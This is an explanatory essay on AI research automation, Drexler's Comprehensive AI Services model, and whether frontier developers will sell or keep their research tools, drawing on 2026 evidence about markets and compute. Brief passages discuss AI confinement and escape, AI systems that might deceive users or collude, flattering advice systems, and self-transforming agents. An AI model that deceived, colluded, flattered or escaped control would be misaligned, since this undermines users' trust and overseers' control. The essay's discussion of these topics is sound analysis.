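# Whether automated AI research is sold as a service or kept in-house: Drexler's services model and the evidence

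## AI research automation and the services model

AI research automation is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) systems to do AI research and development, such as writing code, designing and running experiments, and analysing results. In the 1960s I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, wrote that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, now use their best models to help build the next ones.

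In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that general intelligence would arrive as a growing collection of task-focused AI services, including one that develops new services. He called this model Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. Many readers understood it as a forecast of a market in which numerous firms would buy and sell pieces of automated research. Critics answer that a company with the best research tools would gain more by keeping them to itself. The disagreement depends partly on what AI research consists of and how much of it machines can already do.

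### The tasks of AI research

Suppose a research team suspects that a model would learn mathematics faster if it trained on easy problems before hard ones. The team has to decide whether the idea deserves time and computing power, design an experiment to test it, write the code, collect the problems, start the training run and watch for crashes. It then compares the new model with one trained on the problems in random order, and tells colleagues the result. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) divides such work between two jobs. Research scientists choose and interpret experiments, while research engineers write the software, keep it running and find the bugs, though in practice the roles overlap.

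Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives a finer breakdown in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which lists more than sixty tasks under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. It also rates how far AI automates each task, from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large chunks of a task under close direction. At level 4, labelled "leads", AI completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves.

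Automation of AI research has gone furthest in writing code. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, according to its *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a survey of how much work developers delegate to AI agents (systems that carry out long sequences of actions on their own), cites a share above 90% by November 2026. Engineers still direct and review much of this code, so the share Claude writes is a weaker measure of automation than its ability to finish a job unaided.

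OpenAI estimates that its coding agents have a 79% success rate at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 46% without human intervention in October 2026, up from 23% in March.

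*ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, describes a similar unevenness in the model's development. It places experimentation and monitoring, along with deployment engineering, at level 4 on a five-level scale of autonomy. The design of model architectures and learning algorithms is at level 2, where people specify the procedure and AI executes it. OpenAI's low rate for serving code, which is also engineering, suggests that the work does not divide cleanly into engineering done by machines and ideas left to people.

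AI also does part of the analysis. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes systems that draw charts and pick out patterns across training runs. Toner and colleagues note that developers use language models at massive scale to filter training data and to grade other models' answers, a job human judges once did.

Choosing the questions remains mostly human work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its researchers' agents produced, and that people still set priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. But models are getting better at deciding what to do next. Anthropic examined 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session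 ended, then judged whether the model or the person had chosen better. Anthropic's best model won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because the sample included only moments when the human choice could have been better, the rise is more informative than either percentage.

In a longer trial, Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success meant closing the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power, and designed every experiment themselves. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

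Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Pistillo and colleagues also record that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work that Anthropic measured.

### Drexler's recursive argument

Drexler wrote before any of this, when the available examples were modest programs that searched for better network designs or training settings within limits that people had defined. His argument, which does not depend on those examples, has three steps.

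1. Advances in AI make it possible to automate and speed up human tasks, a little at a time.
2. Whatever parts of AI research machines do not yet do are human tasks.
3. Advances in AI therefore make it possible to automate and speed up AI research itself.

AI research automation is recursive because better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI. No single system has to rewrite itself, since the improvement takes place across many tools, people and procedures. For example, a program that finds faster code may help engineers train a better language model. That model may help them write a harder test, which may expose a flaw in the training method.

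The argument depends mostly on its first step, which Drexler offered as a hypothesis. Anyone who thinks some part of research judgement will resist automation can reject that step, and the conclusion then applies only to the remaining tasks. Drexler expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight "for some time to come", but thought partial automation would still speed up research considerably.

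Drexler was arguing against a different picture of the same feedback loop, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom explored at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). In that picture, a single goal-directed system acquires the skills of an AI researcher and uses them to make itself more capable. Each improvement makes it better at improving itself, until it is far more capable than its makers. Drexler called this a self-transforming agent and argued that it has no natural role in AI development. Research consists of loosely connected tasks, such as designing chips, devising benchmarks and searching for better architectures, and none of them requires competence at everything. Combining them in one agent would make the engineering harder with no compensating advantage.

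Drexler also pointed out that developers already gather data from many copies of a system, build an improved version centrally, test it and then distribute it. A translation program does not need to contain the tools for building translation programs. In his account, advanced AI research could produce a self-transforming agent but does not require one.

Recursive self-improvement, as Anthropic defines it, only partly fits Drexler's services model. The company uses the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says it has not reached that point. Such a system would fit Drexler's account in that it builds a new model without changing itself, but it would do alone the tasks that Drexler expected many systems to share. Current practice also fits his account only partly, because people assign research tasks separately but often give them to copies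 of the same model.

If AI makes a fraction *p* of research work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, research as a whole runs 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster, a relation known as Amdahl's law. If AI does 90% of the work at ten times the human pace, research runs about 5.3 times faster. Even if AI does that 90% instantly, the overall speedup is only ten times, because people still take as long over the other tenth. The experts Toner and colleagues convened disagreed about the remaining tasks. Some expected AI to take them over quickly, so that progress would accelerate. Others expected them to limit progress, or thought that new work for people would keep appearing.

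### Services, models and releases

Drexler uses "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client. The client can be a person, a company, or another program. For example, the perception software in a self-driving car serves the car's planning software. A service therefore need not be sold. A tool that one team at a company runs for another team is a service, even if nobody outside the company knows about it. Drexler did mention that cloud-computing companies were promoting "AI as a service" to other firms, which may be one reason people readily associate the term with a market.

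A service is also distinct from the model that provides it. A general-purpose model, or foundation model, is a large model that a developer trains once on broad data and then adapts to many tasks. Claude and OpenAI's GPT models are examples. The same model can write code and diagnose a failed training run, so a specialised service does not need a specialised model.

Outsiders can use a model in two main ways. Most frontier developers run their models on their own servers and charge for access, which lets them change the price, monitor use or cut a customer off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and run the model themselves. The developer cannot withdraw copies that others already have.

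Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for its own work, whether or not outsiders can also use it. The release lag is the time between a model's first internal use and when outsiders can buy access. Researchers at frontier developers often use new models before release, and Toner and colleagues suggest that a company may hold its best model back for longer if automated research matters to its competitive position. Even a short lag can matter when models improve quickly. Anthropic estimates that the length of task models can reliably complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, a four-month lag leaves outsiders with models that can complete tasks only half as long as the developer's newest models can.

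### Keeping, selling and publishing

The owner of a research tool can use it, for example, to write faster kernels, the short programs that carry out basic calculations on AI chips, such as multiplying large tables of numbers. A faster kernel lets the same training run finish sooner on the same chips. Writing one is a narrow and easily checked task, because the new code must give the same answers as the old in less time.

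AI systems are already very good at work of this kind. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3x speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a 4x speed-up.

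A company that owned a tool for writing faster kernels could keep it in-house. Its training runs would become cheaper, or it could run more experiments on the same budget, and its rivals would not benefit unless they built something similar. This efficiency would be valuable because, according to OpenAI, computing power is one of the factors that limit research progress.

A company with an AI tool that makes code faster can sell access to it. Customers send in their code and get a faster version back, without seeing how the tool works. The company earns revenue, but its customers, who may include competitors, also train models more cheaply. The company might sell to anyone who pays, or only to customers it selects, which is called restricted release.

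The company can instead publish the tool, either by releasing the code and any model weights or by describing the method in enough detail for others to rebuild it. Anyone with suitable chips can then use the tool and improve on it. The company gives up most of its power to charge for the tool and cannot withdraw it later.

A company can combine these choices. Software is easy to copy, so a company that sells a tool can keep using it, although serving customers takes up chips that its own researchers might want. It might start using the tool in January, sell access from July and publish an old version the following year. The release lag would then be six months, during which only its own staff could use the tool. It could also sell one version and keep a stronger one, or keep the tool secret and publish a few of the kernels the tool wrote. Sales or heavy internal use alone therefore don't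 show whether a company is withholding tools from outsiders.

Drexler's three steps hold equally well whether one company owns every such tool or thousands of firms rent them from one another. The steps therefore leave open who gets to use automated research, how soon, and on what terms. Drexler separately addressed who would hold the capability.

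## What Drexler wrote about who would hold automated research

Drexler discussed who would hold automated research in two short sections of the forty in *Reframing Superintelligence*. In section 33 he expected the capacity for AI research to spread widely. In section 34 he wrote that automation is compatible with both centralised and decentralised development, and explained how a leader could widen its lead over everyone else. He gave no probability for either outcome.

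He also made little attempt to reconcile sections 33 and 34, probably because the report began as a series of separate documents. He shared these between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in response to discussions among AI safety researchers, and warned in the preface that he had made only a modest effort to make the terminology consistent. In section 33 he answers people who imagine one AI system far surpassing the rest of the world, while in section 34 he discusses the organisations that do the research.

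### Why the capacity might spread

Section 33 discusses the thought experiment of AI confinement, or "AI in a box", in which a superintelligent system runs on an isolated computer and the people outside try to use its answers without letting it escape. Drexler thought this unrealistic because it puts most of the world's AI capability inside the box. He expected all the other systems together to be far more capable than any single one.

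One of Drexler's reasons was that independent groups, mostly in companies and universities, were doing the leading research at the time, and he expected automation to extend their existing practices gradually. Research tasks are loosely coupled too, so the people who do them need not belong to one organisation. Technologies and applications were also becoming more varied, with separate systems for vision, speech recognition, translation and the design of neural networks. Drexler took this as evidence that no single general-purpose system would come to contain a world-class research process. He added that an AI architecture is software, which developers can train and run many times, on different data and for different purposes, so no system would be the only one at its level.

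Most of these are reasons to expect many systems, but not necessarily many owners. If one company ran ten thousand AI systems of twenty kinds in its own data centres, no single system would outweigh the rest, and the company could copy any of them. Drexler's case against the box would then hold even if no other firm had anything comparable. Only his observation about independent groups concerns organisations directly, and it describes the field as it was when he wrote.

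His remark about cloud companies and "AI as a service" also doesn't show that he expected automated research to be sold. The AI services he listed as already in wide use (translation, image recognition, speech recognition and internet search) were all finished applications. He also described research automation as a set of services, with tasks such as interpreting requests, suggesting implementations and testing systems, but did not say who would sell them or to whom. Firms sell AI applications to one another, which is some reason to think they might also sell the tools for making AI, but Drexler did not draw that conclusion.

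The last section of the report contains another possible reason to expect wide distribution, though Drexler used it mainly to argue that future AI systems would be fast. He asked how a machine that performs 10<sup>15</sup> calculations per second, which cost about $150,000 in 2017, compares with the human brain. His method was to take a task that both can do and estimate what fraction of each it uses:

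*R* = (fraction of the brain's activity) / (fraction of the machine's capacity)

If *R* is above 1, the machine has more capacity than the brain. Google's Inception software, which sorts images into a thousand classes, uses about 1/100,000 of the machine's capacity to handle ten images a second. If similar processing takes 1/1,000 of the brain's activity, *R* is 100. Drexler estimated *R* at about 1,000 for speech recognition and 100 for translation. The brain fractions are rough guesses, and he invited readers to substitute their own.

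If these estimates are even roughly right, many laboratories could afford to run a system with human-level abilities once someone had written the software. Drexler pointed out that a developer can spread the cost of training over any number of finished systems, but the developer must still pay it up front. In section 33 he wrote that access to large-scale computing would probably be critical to staying competitive, which favours rich companies.

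### How one developer could pull ahead

In section 34 Drexler described research as decentralised and gave reasons why that might change. He thought further automation would probably increase the advantages of proprietary tools, integrated systems and large corporate resources. For example, a company whose debugging tool can read all of its code and training logs may find faults sooner than a rival that has to assemble its tools from several suppliers. Drexler still thought research could remain decentralised even with strong automation.

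Drexler was more worried about progress speeding up sharply. If fast-improving proprietary tools drove the acceleration, it could open wide gaps between competing groups and concentrate strong capabilities in a leader.

Accelerating progress widens the capability gap between a leader and a follower even if the time between them stays the same. Suppose the follower is always six months behind, and some measure of capability doubles every *d* months. The leader's score is then 2<sup>6/*d*</sup> times the follower's. That factor is about 1.4 with a doubling time of a year, 4 with three months, and 64 with one month. If the leader's better tools also let it work faster than the follower, the six-month lag will grow too.

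Drexler's scenario depends on the leader keeping its research tools proprietary. If the leader sold them promptly, or published them, followers could use them to speed up their own work. The gap would then be smaller, which could prevent concentration. Drexler did not predict whether the leader would sell its tools.

In section 31, Drexler wrote that using AI for AI research could open a large gap between the first and second contenders in a race, and that a large enough lead in areas such as hacking, strategic planning or economic production could let the winner shape what happened to everyone else. Bostrom had called such advantages "superpowers". By his definition, only one agent can have a particular superpower at a time, because its abilities in that area must substantially exceed those of the rest of civilisation combined. Drexler distinguished superpowers from "supercapabilities",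 which are enormous by present standards but might be shared by many parties. He regarded supercapabilities as a robust consequence of superintelligence. Whether anyone gained a superpower would depend on how events unfolded, and partly on what people chose to do.

His discussion of self-driving cars suggests another advantage for large developers, although he did not present it as one. When *N* cars send their experience to a single development centre, collecting a given amount of driving experience takes 1/*N* of the time one car would need, and the cost of training per car falls in the same proportion. A company with a million cars can collect in one day what a company with 100,000 collects in ten days. The makers of research tools would have a similar advantage if they could learn from how people use those tools.

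Drexler also argued that concentration would not change the nature of the work. He saw only loose connections between which organisation does the research, how its tools are integrated and how the work is divided into tasks. One company could run chip design, benchmark writing and model training as three distinct services, while three companies could each do one of those jobs and link their software so tightly that it worked as a single system. Evidence that research divides into services therefore does not show that many firms provide them.

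Drexler thought policymakers might have reasons either to concentrate strong capabilities in one place or to divide them among organisations. Concentrating them could make them easier to control, while dividing complementary capabilities could make the organisations depend on one another and reveal more of what each was doing. He did not recommend one over the other. He thought wide access to advanced services could help people who intend harm, and would make it easier to build the self-transforming agents that he considered unnecessary and risky.

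### Markets and competition in the 2019 report

The report's vocabulary gives little support to the idea that Drexler was describing a market in research automation. "Vendor" does not appear in the main text. "Market" appears twice, once in a comparison of markets and battlefields as places where quick decisions are an advantage, and once in "market share", in a warning about products that seduce their users. "Customer" appears in "customer service" and "customer relations", and once for shoppers on Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, but never for a buyer of research services.

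Words that begin with "compet-" are much more common, but many of them are forms of "competence". Where Drexler did write about competition, he often meant competition between programs. Section 20, for instance, is about getting trustworthy answers from AI systems that might deceive their users. He proposed that several different systems suggest answers and others look for faults in those answers. Each would get only the information relevant to its task and would keep no memory of earlier rounds. Collusion would be difficult because a single critic could expose it. One laboratory could run all of these systems on its own computers.

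"Service provider" can mislead in the same way, because the clients Drexler describes can be programs. He argued in section 6 that a collection of competing AI service providers does not amount to one large agent with a single goal, and the providers in that argument are individual AI systems. A reader who takes these words in their business sense will often mistake AI systems for companies and customers.

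A few passages concern the economy. Drexler wrote that AI systems typically acquire resources by providing competitive services, and he used the global economy as an example of intelligence without a central mind. He warned that if several developers compete for demand, the most successful advice-giving systems may be the ones that flatter users. In the afterword, he expected advanced AI services to arrive in a competitive world. He evidently assumed a commercial economy with several developers, but none of these passages is about trade in tools for AI research.

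### Where the market reading came from

The economist Robin Hanson's early review, *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), comes closer to describing a market for AI services than anything in Drexler's 2019 report. It summarised Drexler as arguing that powerful AI is safer when it consists of many specific services, "often supplied by separate firms". The part about separate firms seems to be mostly Hanson's addition. The closest passage in the report is about dividing capabilities among organisations, which Drexler offered only as something policymakers might favour.

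Hanson used "lumpy" to mean arriving in large pieces, and he had argued for years that innovation is rarely lumpy enough for one small AI project to overtake the world. Drexler's argument was about whether tasks come in bundles so large that a single system has to handle them all. Hanson then compared large bundles of tasks with large firms and drew on economists' work on what makes firms grow, a subject Drexler did not discuss. The comparison makes it easy to confuse the two kinds of size, but a firm can be very large even if every service it runs is small.

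Hanson also wrote that the services model "seems built on" agoric computing, which Drexler and the computer scientist Mark Miller put forward in 1988. The name comes from *agora*, the Greek word for a marketplace. In Hanson's description, an agoric system consists of many small modules that provide services and have their own resources and property rights. A module that needed more memory might buy it from another module.

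Agoric systems resemble CAIS in that both break a large system into parts that serve one another. But the traders in an agoric system are pieces of software, so a company could run such a market inside its own data centre to allocate memory and processing time, and never sell anything to outsiders. There is also little evidence that the 1988 work shaped the 2019 report. Drexler thanked Miller in the acknowledgements, along with dozens of other people, but did not mention agoric computing or property rights in the main text. Even if CAIS did grow out of the earlier idea, that would not show that Drexler expected firms to trade in automated research.

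### Drexler's later views

OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after Drexler's 2019 report came out. By 2023 Drexler acknowledged that he had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services, whereas later language models could each translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He accepted that this significantly weakened his argument that a single broadly capable system would be needlessly complex, though he did not think it settled the matter. Developers were adapting general models to particular jobs through further training and instructions, and he concluded that general ability makes specialised roles easier to fill.

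Drexler was then reviewing the report section by section, but he skipped sections 26 to 37, including 33 and 34, as too speculative or beside the point. He therefore revised his account of how developers would build AI services without revisiting who would hold them.

Drexler has since moved to RAND Europe, a research institute, where he studies the geopolitical implications of advanced AI, according to his *About the Author*. He has returned to research automation in his newsletter, where *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* describes AI as increasingly automating its own advancement. In *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation*, he argues that as AI makes AI development easier, the important question becomes what people should build first, rather than what they can build.

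According to Drexler, most AI research aims at incremental advances, and groups with larger ambitions usually bet on a conceptual breakthrough or on scale. Few attempt the laborious work of joining many components into one powerful system, but he thinks automation is making that work easier.

Cheaper integration could spread capability more widely or concentrate it. A small team might assemble a system that once required a large engineering staff. But a company that already owns most of the components could combine them itself and rely less on outside suppliers.

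An automatically generated summary of Drexler's recent work lists the future of economic concentration among the questions he leaves underexplored. The staff of the Effective Altruism Forum posted it as a comment under a reader's guide called *how and why to read drexler on ai*. The summary is weak evidence about his views, but it matches what he wrote in 2019.

### The four claims

The market reading combines four claims about AI research automation:

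1. It comes as separable services.
2. The services are specialised.
3. Outsiders can buy them.
4. The capability is spread over many firms.

Drexler was most confident that the services are separable. He called it "safe to assert" that complex services would be neither atomised nor monolithic. He expected automation to preserve the familiar structure of development, in which researchers produce general components and methods and developers combine them into systems for particular tasks. He described the services model as both descriptive and prescriptive, and recommended it partly because separate components are easier to test and constrain. He also hedged some of his predictions, writing for example that different services "will or readily could" run on substantially distinct systems, a claim that would remain true even if developers chose to combine them.

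He was nearly as firm in 2019 that the services would be specialised. He pointed out that organic chemistry and financial management have so little in common that people learn them separately, and he expected the same of machines. He also cited a translation system containing thousands of small networks, called experts. A managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them, and during training the experts came to specialise in different aspects of language without anyone assigning them roles. This is good evidence that specialisation is useful, but it does little to show that specialised services will be separate products, because all the experts belonged to one model. After his concession about language models, the claim remains mainly in a weaker form, in which the roles are specialised but the underlying model may be general.

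Drexler gave little argument that outsiders can buy the services. He observed that cloud companies promoted AI to other firms, and he assumed a commercial economy, but he gave no reason why the owner of a powerful research tool would sell it.

Drexler expected the capability to be spread over many organisations, at least at first. He wrote "we can expect" in section 33, but his warning in section 34 makes that expectation conditional on progress not accelerating steeply because of proprietary tools. If one developer did pull far ahead that way, his forecast of wide distribution would be wrong, though he had described how a developer could do so.

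## The objection that general-purpose models leave few suppliers

The claim that services would be specialised is connected to the claim that many firms would supply them. A small firm can compete by building a single AI system if every task needs its own, but if one system can do most tasks, the few companies able to build it may end up supplying everyone else. Critics questioned specialisation as soon as Drexler's report came out in 2019. The argument about suppliers came in 2023, once large language models had shown how much a single system could do.

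### Separate services and unified systems

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah based his objection on the recent history of machine learning. Engineers can build a speech translator from separate components that transcribe the words, translate the text and read the result aloud. Or they can train a single network end to end on recordings and their spoken translations, so that it learns its own intermediate steps. In a passage that Hanson quoted in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Shah observed that end-to-end training had already beaten the component approach in computer vision and language processing and seemed to be doing the same in robotics. He expected separate services to come first, because they need less computing power, and a unified system to overtake them later at most tasks.

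Shah restated the point more carefully two years later, arguing that end-to-end training works better once there is enough data, computing power and model capacity, and that harder tasks need more of all three. So at any given time, structured systems would handle the most complex tasks, and unified systems would gradually take those over while people found harder ones. Current research agents fit this description fairly well. A single model writes and debugs a program, but people still divide a large project among many copies of it.

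Drexler replied to Shah that nobody can train a broad set of abilities end to end, because each ability has its own inputs and outputs. Shah accepted that modular systems would cope better with unfamiliar situations, but still expected a unified system to perform better at any particular task.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, argued in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that if many services need similar faculties, it is probably more efficient to unify them. People use most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do. A system that learns new tasks quickly also saves its owner from retraining it for each one. Ngo also doubted that many complex tasks divide cleanly. While writing about Drexler's ideas, he had to keep an overall impression of them in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how one service would hold that impression while another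 wrote the essay.

The evidence from language models mostly supports Ngo on this point. Drexler's examples of unrelated subjects, organic chemistry and financial management, both require understanding a question, working through several steps and noticing mistakes. A model that learns these skills once can use them in both subjects.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson thought the critics were repeating an old mistake about capitalism. Marx and Engels expected one firm to end up dominating each industry, and many people still find that plausible. Hanson said most scholars do not expect unregulated firms to become huge. Economists who study whether firms should make or buy what they need find that making it in-house works better when it requires close coordination with the firm's main decisions, or when it is hard to write a useful contract with an outsider. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more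 efficient.

He also thought the critics exaggerated how unified future systems would be. The best machine-learning systems of 2019 already had a lot of internal structure, and he expected systems of much larger scope to need more. This prediction about design is reasonable but has little bearing on the number of suppliers.

Hanson's argument about firms is more relevant, but it describes a general tendency, and some industries have fixed costs so high that only a few firms can cover them. He himself listed other causes of large technology firms, including patent pools, the fixed cost of complying with regulation, and taxes on exchanges between firms but not within them. The regulatory cause came up again in September 2026, during a debate over slowing AI development. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reported critics' concern that a slowdown could entrench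 the leading companies just as many others were trying to catch up.

### The cost of a shared model

In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett used an invented example to show how general-purpose models change the economics. Suppose it costs $1 trillion to automate any one task, such as translating languages, stacking boxes or driving cars, and each task needs a system built from scratch. Now suppose instead that a company can build a general model for $999 billion and adapt it to any task for another $1 billion. For *n* tasks, the costs in billions of dollars are:

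- separate systems: 1,000*n*
- a shared model: 999 + *n*

| Tasks automated | Separate systems | Shared model | Shared model, cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion | $100.9 billion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion | about $11 billion |

The shared model saves nothing on a single task but is about 91 times cheaper for 100 tasks. Barnett used the example to argue that automation could arrive suddenly, since a company would automate almost nothing until it had spent the $999 billion and could then automate almost everything.

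The example also shows why suppliers would be few. With separate systems, 100 firms that each automate one task spend $100 trillion in total, the same as one firm that automates all 100, so a large firm has no cost advantage. With a general model, ten firms that each build their own and automate ten tasks spend $10.09 trillion in total, while a single firm could automate all 100 for $1.099 trillion. Each of the ten has to recover about $101 billion per task, while a firm that serves the whole market can break even at about $11 billion per task. Once several firms have paid for a general model, each gains by taking any customer who pays more than the $1 billion cost of adaptation. If this competition pushed prices close to $1 billion, the firms would never recover the $999 billion each spent on its general model.

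The advantage depends on how much of the cost the tasks share. If the general model cost $500 billion and each adaptation another $500 billion, sharing could never cut the total cost by more than half, however many tasks there were. A small firm might survive that disadvantage by knowing its customers better. Barnett believed real costs were close to his lopsided version, in which the tasks share most of the cost, and that a developer even a hundredfold behind the leader would have practically no market share.

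### Many products on a few models

A firm that cannot afford to develop a general model can pay to use someone else's. In Barnett's example, a model's owner could recover the $999 billion it spent on the model by charging 100 customers $9.99 billion each. Each customer would then spend another $1 billion adapting the model, so a specialised product would cost it about $11 billion to develop instead of $1 trillion. The customers could all sell different products that run on the same model.

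Specialised products also cost less to run. Each time a general model answers, it uses some computing power on abilities that the task does not need. Barnett expected developers to compress an adapted model as far as they could without making it unacceptably worse at its job. Translation might need only a small model, while a chief executive's work might justify the full one.

Specialisation and concentration can therefore exist together. Many suppliers sell translation tools, coding assistants and legal research products, but these products may all run on three or four underlying models. For AI research, the underlying model matters more than the products built on it, because it supplies most of the ability to write code and interpret results. A firm that sells an experiment-planning tool built on a rented model adds something of its own, but it depends on a supplier that may also be a competitor.

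Barnett thought this concentration was consistent with Drexler's model, though a major change to the picture many readers had formed. One reader of Barnett's argument recalled Drexler saying he could easily imagine all the services on one floor of the AI company DeepMind's building. This is only a recollection, but it agrees with what Drexler wrote about centralised development.

### How many firms lead in 2026

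Very few companies have recently held the record for the most capable model. Between August 2025 and June 2026, eight models set a new high on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines results from many tests. OpenAI built six of them, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic built one each. In November 2026 the top two models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

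The leading models have similar scores. Claude Fable 5 set a record score of 162.5 in June 2026, against 161.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April. The record had risen about 12.5 points in the previous ten months, so the 0.8-point gap equals less than three weeks of progress at the average rate. Other developers are not far behind. In July, *Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8, and Anthropic's (potential) Unravelling* (Gryc, 2026) described two Chinese open-weight models as allegedly close to Fable 5.

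The market has therefore not narrowed to the single supplier that would be cheapest in Barnett's example. Demand is evidently large enough to support several general models, even though each company pays for its own. The models are also not fully interchangeable. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* records that when GPT-6 Astra led the index in September, it was ahead in mathematics but not in software engineering.

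Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, considers the market's structure unsettled and describes four possible futures. They differ in how much capital a developer needs and in whether models become interchangeable. The future closest to the market reading of Drexler has cheap entry and developers that lead in separate niches. If entry stays expensive, a few giants sell either distinctive models or, like oil companies, much the same product. Which future is more likely depends on what a new developer would need to catch up.

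### Know-how and computing power

The usual reason given for expecting few suppliers is computing power, on the assumption that a better model needs a larger training run. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave reason to doubt that assumption in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026), where he wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains in capability. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training. He added that computing power was still perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

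A training run of that size is affordable for many companies. If a chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, 10<sup>26</sup> operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick, in a message that Willison (2025) reproduced, that an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

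Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models but not necessarily the strongest. Vladimir Nesov, commenting under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could have used more without contradicting it. The figure also describes finished models, not the many experiments a developer runs before deciding how to train one.

Anthropic's total spending is far larger than the cost of one training run. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of that presumably pays for serving customers, but a $140 million training run would still be less than half a percent of a year's spending at the current rate of about $40 billion.

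The best statistical study of the question reaches a different conclusion from Kaplan's. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, examined 809 models released between late 2022 and March 2025. They wanted to know how much of a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge and reasoning test, came from computing power and how much from methods. For a model that answers a fraction *y* of the questions correctly, they estimated:

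ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = constant + 0.79 × log<sub>10</sub>(training operations) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect captures improvements that spread across the whole field, and the developer effect captures what one company does better than others with the same computing power. Dividing an effect by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result converts it into an equivalent multiple of computing power. Microsoft's developer effect of 1.41, for example, means that a typical small developer would need about 60 times as much computing power as Microsoft to reach the same score. It would need only 2.3 times as much as DeepSeek.

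These differences are large, but computing power varied even more. The top model at the end of the period used about 5,000 times as many operations as the top model at the beginning, and Mertens and colleagues attributed 80–90% of performance at the frontier to computing power. Company know-how mattered more for small, efficient models. On this evidence, a firm without access to enormous numbers of chips could build a good cheap model but not one at the frontier.

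The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The study's data end in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and account for much of the progress since then. The study also relies on outside estimates for the largest closed models, although its main result holds without them. One of those estimates puts GPT-4.5, the top model in the data, at about 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Most of the 2026 Claude models used less than a fortieth of that, and the best of these are far more capable. Even if the estimate is several times too high, better methods must explain much of the improvement.

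Better methods, however, also take computing power to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)<sup>0.55</sup> × (computing power for research)<sup>0.45</sup>

A newcomer with the same research staff as the leader but a tenth of the computing power would progress at about 35% of the leader's rate, and one with a hundredth would progress at 13%. The exponents behind these figures are only assumptions, but research labour and computing power clearly depend on each other, since researchers cannot tell which ideas work without running experiments. AI agents make the disadvantage worse because the research labour they supply also runs on chips.

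Small experiments can also be misleading, because some methods help little, or even do harm, in a small training run and become valuable only in a large one (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is an example. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites experiments in which its advantage over the older LSTM design was equivalent to about 6 times as much computing power at 10<sup>15</sup> operations, and 28 times at 10<sup>17</sup>. A laboratory that could run only the smaller test would have badly underestimated the transformer's advantage at larger scale.

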